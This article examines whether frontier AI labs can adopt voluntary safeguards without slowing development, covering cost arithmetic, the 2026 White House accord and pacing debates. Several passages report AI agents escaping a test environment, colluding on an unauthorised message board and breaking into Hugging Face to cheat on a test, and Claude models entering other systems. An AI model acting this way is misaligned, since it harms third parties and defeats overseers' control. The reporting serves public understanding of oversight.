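# Can AI companies adopt voluntary safeguards without slowing development much?

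## What counts as a safeguard, and what counts as slowing down

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They all try to keep their models from causing serious harm by testing for dangerous abilities, blocking certain requests, guarding models against theft and occasionally holding one back. Such a measure is a voluntary safeguard if no law requires the lab to take it. US federal policy on frontier AI relies mainly on voluntary safeguards, and company leaders often present them as compatible with rapid progress.

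Industry leaders disagree about how compatible safeguards are with rapid development. When six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, signed the accord, but that month he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The two may disagree less than it sounds, because Huang was defending an agreement about audits and internal controls, while Amodei was writing about the rate of progress.

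The answer affects whether policymakers can rely on voluntary promises. If safeguards take little time or money, a lab loses little by keeping its word, and promises may be enough. If they take a lot, investors earn less, customers get later or weaker products, or the lab loses ground to rivals. Promises then seem less reliable, because companies can withdraw from them at any time with few immediate consequences (Wildeford, *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*).

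The line between voluntary and required safeguards is becoming less clear, and the voluntary part is increasingly whatever a lab does beyond the legal minimum. Most large labs now have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards the lab will apply when a model reaches set danger levels. OpenAI has two. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI rules, and it uses its *Preparedness Framework* to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

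### Safeguards by stage

Some safeguards apply during training. Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests and to act as people intend, and they seal off the computers used for training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, had gone further by calling for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

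Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs a broad set of tests under its Frontier Governance Framework to estimate whether the model has reached a new tier of risk. Some of these tests can rule out a new tier, but none can confirm that the model has reached one, so the company also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as outside evaluations and red-teaming, in which human experts attack the model. If the quick tests rule out a new tier, testing presumably doesn't delay release for long.

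After releasing the model, the lab filters and monitors its use. Automated classifiers flag dangerous requests or answers, and human reviewers investigate the worrying ones. This work continues as long as the model is in service, so the lab keeps paying for it as customers use the model.

Labs also protect the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A thief who copies them has the model without any of the filters. OpenAI lists encryption, constant monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access. The lab's own researchers work under such controls every day, before and after any release.

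Internal use is a newer concern, because labs use their latest models to build the next ones. If each generation of models builds a more capable one, the result is recursive self-improvement. One safeguard against it is a fixed waiting period after training, during which a lab may not use a new model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quoted the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* to attack it as hopelessly small.

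Reporting and auditing apply at all these stages. Labs publish what their models can and cannot do, report incidents, and let outsiders check whether the other safeguards work. In the most intrusive form, an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

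A plain pause fits none of these stages. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) in a personal capacity. The paper distinguishes the ability to develop new capabilities safely, the ability to track risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Testing, filtering, security and audit serve the first two. If they slow a lab down, that is a side effect engineers can try to reduce. Restraint delays development on purpose. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, is a form of restraint and always slows development.

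Amodei's second essay sets out five principles for legislation, some of which are safeguards and some of which slow development. Three would have labs assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, all of which a lab could in principle do without slowing down. The other two, pacing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, work only if they slow development. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as both infeasible and undesirable.

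### Five kinds of cost

People who call a safeguard a small or ruinous burden may be referring to any of five things. The simplest is money, which goes to auditors' fees, salaries and security equipment. The second is staff, which is separate from money because few people can assess a frontier model and a bigger budget doesn't quickly produce more of them. The third is compute, since tests and monitoring use some of the computing power that labs need to train, study and run models. The fourth is model quality, which can suffer if a safer model refuses harmless requests or solves fewer problems. Researchers call this loss, together with any extra compute that safety requires, the alignment tax. The fifth is calendar time.

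A safeguard slows development only if it adds calendar time. If it uses other resources, it causes delay when the lab cannot buy more of them. Suppose monitoring takes 5% of the chips set aside for a 90-day training run. If the lab cannot get more chips, the run takes 90 ÷ 0.95, or just under 95 days. If it can rent replacements, the run ends on schedule and the lab pays for the extra chips. Whether monitoring slows development therefore depends partly on the chip market.

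Delays can also cost money. A finished model earns nothing from customers while it is under review, and for a company with large computing bills, that lost revenue may be a bigger burden than the reviewers' salaries.

### Release delay, capability delay and the critical path

Calendar delay can be further divided into release delay, which is how much later a finished model reaches customers, and capability delay, which is how much later AI reaches a given level of ability. A safeguard can cause a good deal of release delay without causing any capability delay.

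A safeguard slows AI development only if it delays the critical path, the project management term for the chain of steps that sets a project's finishing date. If builders can wire a house while the roofers are still working, a slow electrician need not delay the roof. In AI development, the critical path is the chain of steps that determines when the next model is ready.

In this invented example, a lab trains a new model every 90 days and releases each one immediately. Later, it adds a 30-day safety review between training and release. The table shows the day each model finishes training and, after the slash, the day customers get it.

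| | No review | Next model developed during the review | Next model waits for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 120 | 90 / 120 |
| Model 2 | 180 / 180 | 180 / 210 | 210 / 240 |
| Model 3 | 270 / 270 | 270 / 300 | 330 / 360 |
| Model 4 | 360 / 360 | 360 / 390 | 450 / 480 |

If a lab works on the next model during a 30-day review, each model reaches customers 30 days later than it would without the review, but the lab still makes about four models a year. If the lab needs the reviewed model to build the next one, the same review lengthens the cycle from 90 days to 120, and the lab makes about three models a year. The delay also accumulates, so training for the fourth model finishes 90 days late.

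Real labs probably fall between these two. A new model may help write code or prepare training data for its successor, but during a review the researchers can do the same work somewhat more slowly with the previous model. Let *s* be the speed of development during the review as a share of its normal speed. The cycle then lasts 90 + 30 × (1 − *s*) days. That is 90 days if development continues at full speed (*s* = 1), 120 if it stops (*s* = 0), and 93 if the older model is nearly as useful (say, *s* = 0.9).

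Gould and Bostock (2026) rely on the same mechanism in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their model of AI progress, research continues during a waiting period using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The 126 days is the total delay in reaching artificial superintelligence (ASI), with the wait repeated for each new frontier model.

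The simple arithmetic omits some sources of delay. A review that runs alongside development still delays the next model if it uses people or chips that model needs. Delaying a release can also delay later capabilities, since revenue from released models helps pay for the next training run. The slowdown also depends heavily on the length of the cycle. If the same blocking review were added to a 720-day cycle, the lab would produce 4% fewer models. As development speeds up, a check of fixed length takes a larger share of each cycle, so a safeguard that caused little slowdown a few years ago may cause a substantial one now.

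Some safeguards are on the critical path by design. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release, which can stop work on the model itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to put off pre-training its next model until at least January. That delay is also on the critical path, because pre-training is the long first phase of building a model and the later phases have to wait for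 it.

A gate on release alone slows development less, but it guards against fewer dangers. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a lab can create danger without deploying anything, for instance if someone steals its research discoveries and uses them to cause harm.

"Slowing development much" is still ambiguous in two ways. First, it could refer to one lab or the whole field. A capability delay at a single lab delays the field only if that lab is ahead or the others wait too. Second, there is no agreed figure for "much". Amodei has written of pacing that might provide "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. A 30-day review is trivial on that scale, which matters to someone concerned with the date of superintelligence, but it takes up a third of a 90-day development cycle for someone running a product launch.

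### The main promises, by date

- 21 July 2023: seven companies promise testing before release, protection of model weights and public reporting, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- 12 September 2023: eight more companies join, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
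- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, a date that OpenAI (2025) gave in a progress update.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 bring out frameworks of their own around the Paris AI summit, as Wildeford recorded.
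- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, reported.

On paper, most of these promises would not hold up development. The 2023 commitments call for testing before release, so a lab could honour them in full while training its next model. The strongest exception is in the Seoul text, whose signatories undertook, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar conditions for halting development in labs' own frameworks. But the companies set the Seoul thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", so each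 lab has considerable say over whether it would ever have to stop.

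## The case that safeguards cost little

A lab that sets its own stopping point can promise a lot without expecting to stop. Supporters of voluntary safeguards offer a more charitable view, that companies sign because most of the measures cost little and some may pay for themselves. Hardly anyone claims that every safeguard is free, and those who argue that costs are low make quite different claims.

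Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the state's law on frontier AI, praised Anthropic for leading on both responsible practices and product performance and said the two "aren't mutually exclusive", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, but his claim is about one successful company. Huang said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", a remark mainly about public confidence, according to Basu (2026) in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, thinks a lab can gain large safety benefits while giving up little if it chooses well. Amodei believes that safety can help a company attract staff and customers, but he also wants labs to slow down.

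### Labs already do much of it

A new rule adds little burden for a company that already follows it. Anthropic (2025) used this argument when it endorsed SB 53, a California bill. The bill required large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Companies that broke their own published commitments would face fines. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches "while vigorously competing at the frontier".

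Anthropic had similarly argued, in its response to a draft report by California's working group on frontier models, that transparency, if done thoughtfully, can be a "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence about a new technology, and that governments could encourage it without impeding innovation. Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic described the law's requirements as "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow".

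This argument is fairly strong for disclosure. Several labs published frameworks and risk assessments during years of very rapid progress, so publishing them can't have slowed development much. But the argument covers only the delay that a law adds to what labs already do. If a lab already spends 20 days testing each model and a new law requires exactly those tests, the law adds no delay beyond paperwork, but the testing still takes 20 days.

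Anthropic's other reason for supporting the bill is hard to reconcile with the first. Without a law, it wrote, competition could give labs "growing incentives to dial back" their safety work and their disclosures. A company has no competitive reason to drop a practice that doesn't burden it. Perhaps the practices were a small burden in 2025 and Anthropic expected the burden to grow. In its later statement, it named both more capable models and fiercer competition as circumstances in which a lab might quietly abandon its commitments. If the burden does grow, the effect of disclosure on labs in 2025 is a poor guide to its effect under stronger competition.

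SB 53 also placed a light burden on companies partly because lawmakers had removed a demanding requirement for third-party audits. They did so in early September 2025, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*, and technology companies had earlier fought such audits as overly burdensome. Most of what remained was disclosure. A company must publish a framework and follow it, but it writes the framework itself. Anthropic preferred this to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of a bill that had failed the year before. It also welcomed the exemption for startups, which it said should not bear "unnecessary regulatory burdens". So even a supporter saw the burden as low for companies of a certain size, not for all companies.

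### One lab pays and the others copy

Labs can also develop safeguards that nobody uses yet, as Holden Karnofsky argued in an interview recorded in July 2025. The summary accompanying 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* says one way for a frontier lab to reduce risk is to develop "cheap, practical safety measures other companies might adopt". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, quoted the remark he considered the key insight, which was that a company that makes the right choices can pay "very small amounts" of safety tax (another name for the alignment tax) and "have very big safety benefits".

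The argument depends on safeguards being easier to adopt than to invent. The first lab to build a filter for questions about biological weapons has to decide what counts as dangerous, collect examples, and test which methods fail. If it publishes the results, a second lab can skip most of that work. Suppose inventing the filter takes 100 months of staff time and installing a published version takes 10. Five labs that each invent their own would need 500 months in total, while one inventing it and four copying it would need 140. After that, each lab pays mainly to run the filter, and running costs can fall too, as they have for classifiers.

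Competition may speed up the development of safety tools. Some people worry that labs in a hurry to release new models will skimp on testing. In *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, Will Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replies that the same pressure has created "powerful incentives to build better alignment tools". One of these tools is Petri, an automated auditor that holds realistic conversations with a model to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. Such a tool could ease the shortage of skilled evaluators by running many conversations at once and leaving a lab's few human experts to concentrate on the worrying ones. It still uses compute, and somebody has to judge the results.

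Karnofsky doesn't claim that safeguards that barely slow development will be enough. He thinks humanity is handling the arrival of highly capable AI about as badly as possible and that developers are taking far more risk than they should, although he puts the odds of things going well at roughly even. He also rejects the common view that every lab wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, it matters a great deal how much a safeguard slows development, because a company that isn't worried about the risks has little reason to accept a large delay. It may still adopt a safeguard that causes almost no delay, especially if customers or regulators are asking for it.

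When other labs copy a safeguard, that shows they could adopt it without slowing development much, but not that it prevents the harm. Labs copy the safeguards that slow them little and skip the ones that would slow them more. Anyone who looks only at the safeguards in wide use will therefore conclude that safety barely slows development, however much the skipped ones would have slowed it. A fair estimate would have to include the measures that labs considered and rejected, which they seldom publish.

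The argument is also stronger for techniques, such as filters, than for waiting periods. A lab can copy another company's filter in a fraction of the time it took to develop, but a 14-day waiting period still takes 14 days at every lab that adopts it.

### The race to the top

Amodei goes further than Karnofsky, because he thinks a lab also benefits from being careful. In his September 2026 essay, he described his "race to the top" strategy as an effort to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". In the November essay, he defined it more exactly as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", and then using "market-like forces" to spread them through the industry. He denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

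He expects the forces to work in several ways. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once a lab has published them, much as Karnofsky hopes. Detailed public risk analyses help outsiders oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt similar practices.

Amodei offers evidence from hiring. He wrote that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some good practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. After a few candidates have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become "much more interested in X". He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

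If safeguards help a lab hire, that considerably offsets the staff time they use, because skilled staff are scarce. The lab may end up with more capacity than before, and could even work faster.

However, the evidence is thin. It is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, X does not refer to a specific practice, and a rival that is "much more interested" in something has not yet adopted it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the dynamic usually has good effects but could mislead rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite X because they think Anthropic values it, which would give rivals a false impression of how much X matters to recruits.

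Customers also put pressure on companies. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that companies hurry to fix unreliable models when customers get upset, and that when one lab finds a fix, its competitors feel pressed to find one quickly. But the essay argues that "creating pressure to be safer" is different from "making sure nobody acts unsafely". It calls this gap the adoption problem, because every relevant developer has to adopt practices that are safe enough. A careless lab can stay in business even if the market rewards more careful ones for years.

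Customers also reward only the safeguards they can see. They soon notice when a model lies about having finished a task, but very few people outside a lab can tell how well the lab protects its model weights or what it lets a new model do internally before release. Safeguards in those areas probably win less business than a more truthful chatbot does, even where they matter more in a serious accident.

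Amodei says the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, which can pull others up "with more force", but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The strategy might therefore make safeguards easier for companies to adopt while also bringing dangerous capabilities sooner. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers Anthropic's "top" to be "still woefully inadequate", so in his view the better practices do not make up for the faster race.

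Amodei does not believe that caution is always good for business. He wrote that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", to act on its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. If Anthropic did have to give up part of its lead, those choices were a significant commercial sacrifice. Amodei also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

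### Care that saves time

People who want AI to advance quickly have their own reason to favour caution, because accidents cause delays. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), an essay on this theme, takes the position of accelerationists, who want technology to develop faster. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular with soldiers, who use it to mean that people who hurry make mistakes and then lose time correcting them.

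A safety check saves time on average when the chance that it prevents an accident is greater than the length of the check divided by the length of the stoppage the accident would cause. For example, if a check takes 5 days and the accident would stop a lab's work for 30, the check saves time on average if it prevents such an accident more than once in every six uses.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits the pattern. At the end of September, Basu noted, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By then safety problems were delaying OpenAI. It had just halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would postpone its stock market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions". Heeding the warnings might have caused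 less delay, but the time needed to act on them is unknown, and one company's bad year doesn't establish how often precautions save time.

The argument is weaker for harm to other people. In the worst incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei described the economic damage as minimal. A lab whose agents attack someone else's computers loses no working days unless it decides to stop work or someone forces it to. A company that counts only its own lost time will therefore check too little.

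A similar problem arises with rare disasters. If a lab faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would set it back a year, the expected delay is about nine hours. A lab that cared only about its schedule would spend no more than nine hours per model on preventing that accident, even if it could kill many people. Wanting to move quickly is therefore a good reason to check for common failures that the lab itself has to clean up, but a much weaker reason to run long checks for unlikely catastrophes.

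A related claim is that slowing down would suit the leading labs anyway. The business analyst Ben Thompson accepts that calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that the labs would also gain strategically from having time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models have caused. Amodei has argued that if labs slowed down in a coordinated way, they could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both are discussing whether a slowdown would hurt the companies, and both assume that new capabilities would come later, so their arguments don't show that labs can adopt safeguards and keep the same pace.

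### The accord of 29 September 2026

The clearest attempt to base a policy on safeguards that barely slow development is the agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Some of the industry's leaders had just called for slower development, and three of the companies had disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic, one of the three, had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

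President Trump signed the document with six executives: Amodei for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The White House calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to substitute for "artificial intelligence". But the signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The text fills one page and is followed by a page of signatures.

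The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
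2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

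The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as their models improve, which gives them a chance to copy each other's methods, as Karnofsky hopes they will. The stated purpose of the four layers is to give each company, its customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, which fits Huang's point about trust.

The accord contains no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). The text does allow that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into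 laws or regulations".

Trump ruled out a slowdown on the same day. At another event, he said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that will outdo the industrial revolution, and he promised that the government would not limit AI development. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month in which 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development.

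Much of the accord was not new to the companies. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The table compares the four layers with earlier practice at Anthropic and OpenAI, and shows what each layer would probably add to a lab's schedule.

| Layer | Earlier practice | Likely effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Both labs had frameworks covering cyber, biological and chemical risks | Small, except for new work to stop models from hacking |
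| Internal checking team | Both labs had staff working on safety and security | Small if the team works alongside development |
| External auditor | Anthropic used third-party testers and had just committed to embedded evaluators; OpenAI's framework provided for outside evaluations | Small unless a model has to wait for the result |
| Board committee | Depends on the company's existing board | Small, since directors review reports and do not build models |

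The external audit is the most substantial of the four, given that companies had fought compulsory audits in earlier bills. Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had begun working with, but the accord's audit is less demanding than what he calls for. Embedded evaluators help to assess how a lab trains its models, while the accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls are operating as intended. The company chooses those controls, so a lab could pass with weak ones that worked as designed.

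The accord also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to halt development in extreme cases. A company must fix the problems its auditors find, which might take a long time if it read the duty strictly. But none of the accord's layers sets a deadline for the repairs or requires a company to delay training or release until they are finished. A lab could probably comply with the whole accord without moving the date of its next model, and most signatories had already budgeted for much of the expense. The cost is low because the accord requires little new work, so it doesn't show that stronger controls would cost as little.

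The signatories and their critics disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and the freedom innovation needs, and pointed out that companies also innovate in safety and security. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" so soon after the hacking incidents. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quoted Amodei telling the gathering that "we can win safely", but he stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start".

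Brockman had signed the accord for OpenAI. In a television interview the same day, Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The accord doesn't call for any company to forgo training a model.

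## The case that effective safeguards must slow development

Critics of agreements such as the accord think that time to study a model is what a lab most needs to make it safe, and that the lab can get enough time only by delaying the next model.

The argument is that developers need time to understand a new model. They have to find out what it can do, how it behaves when nobody seems to be watching, why it misbehaves, and whether a fix has removed the bad behaviour or only hidden it. Meanwhile, AI models do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so the time between models shrinks. If the time needed to study each model doesn't shrink as quickly, a lab will eventually finish the next model before it understands the last one. From then on, the lab has to either delay development or let safety work fall behind.

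AI also speeds up safety research, so the conclusion depends on which kind of work speeds up more. Suppose a lab takes 180 days to build a model and 60 days to understand it. Assume AI can't shorten 20 of those 60 days, because people have to read the findings, argue about them and watch the model in use, but speeds up all the other work equally.

| Speed-up from AI | Days to build the next model | Days to understand the last one |
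|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 60 |
| 4 times | 45 | 30 |
| 7 times | 26 | 26 |
| 10 times | 18 | 24 |

With a speed-up of up to seven times, this lab can study every model fully without waiting. At ten times, it must either wait six days per model or build on a model it doesn't yet understand. A second team could prevent a backlog by studying every other model, but the lab would still finish studying each model six days after completing its successor.

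Building a model also has parts that AI can't shorten, such as long training runs on a limited stock of chips. If 30 of the 180 building days were fixed, building would take longer than understanding however much AI sped up the rest of the work, and the lab would never have to wait. Rapid progress therefore makes safeguards slow development only if the fixed part of understanding a model is longer than the fixed part of building one. It may well be, especially if more capable models take longer to understand because they can do more and are better at noticing when they are being tested.

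### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an accident at OpenAI showed what can happen when a lab builds a model it does not fully understand. While OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack software, the models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test, and they obtained information that raised their scores. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

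The immediate damage was limited, but observers told Booth the incident was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI couldn't contain this one.

Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, a safety research group, then investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 700 agents isolated from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

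OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones that go against what their developers want, to solve hard tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, published by OpenAI, also says that the model mainly responsible was a research model the company used only internally. Tests run just before release would therefore have come too late.

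The incident supports the argument about time fairly well. The outside investigators spent only six days on site, but their report came out five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. A lab that produces a new model every few weeks could have built another model by then.

However, some of the failures could probably have been fixed without delaying development for long. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited security at dozens of technology companies, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off. An OpenAI employee said that the company didn't, by default, monitor models under evaluation. By November, OpenAI had paused some training and was monitoring most uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

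The same employee doubted that such repairs would be enough, because nobody can "patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". If the employee is right, labs also have to make models less inclined to break out, which requires understanding why models misbehave.

### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking for a way to slow down. It had 1,134 signatures at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. Some of the signatories were in charge of the research, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

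The letter's signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might need the option to "buy time", but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

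The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow AI development, but news reports such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said they had urged the government to slow it. Signing the letter did not commit any company to anything, which may be one reason so many senior people could agree on it.

Some signatories added stronger comments in a personal capacity. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, expected models that significantly raise the stakes to arrive "every couple of weeks" and worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

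### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing down. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, he argued, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He pointed to milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and urged every frontier lab to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

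He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every lab admits them to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
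3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

The evaluators can check whether a lab is keeping a promise to slow down, but the delay itself comes from the limits that labs and governments agree on in the other two steps. Amodei thought the easiest global agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

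In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense and asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in interesting ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers can reproduce a failure, look for its cause and test a remedy.

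This is a good reason to think that time has become more valuable to alignment researchers, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would have been useless in 2023. Amodei also wants more time for public deliberation, which legislators could have started when models were weak. His reasoning also implies that labs should slow down during a fairly short period, when models are capable enough to show serious problems but not yet to cause a catastrophe. If he is right about the botnet, that period could be over within a year.

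### Who agreed

The leaders of three rival labs backed Amodei within nine hours of his publishing at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 11 a.m. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

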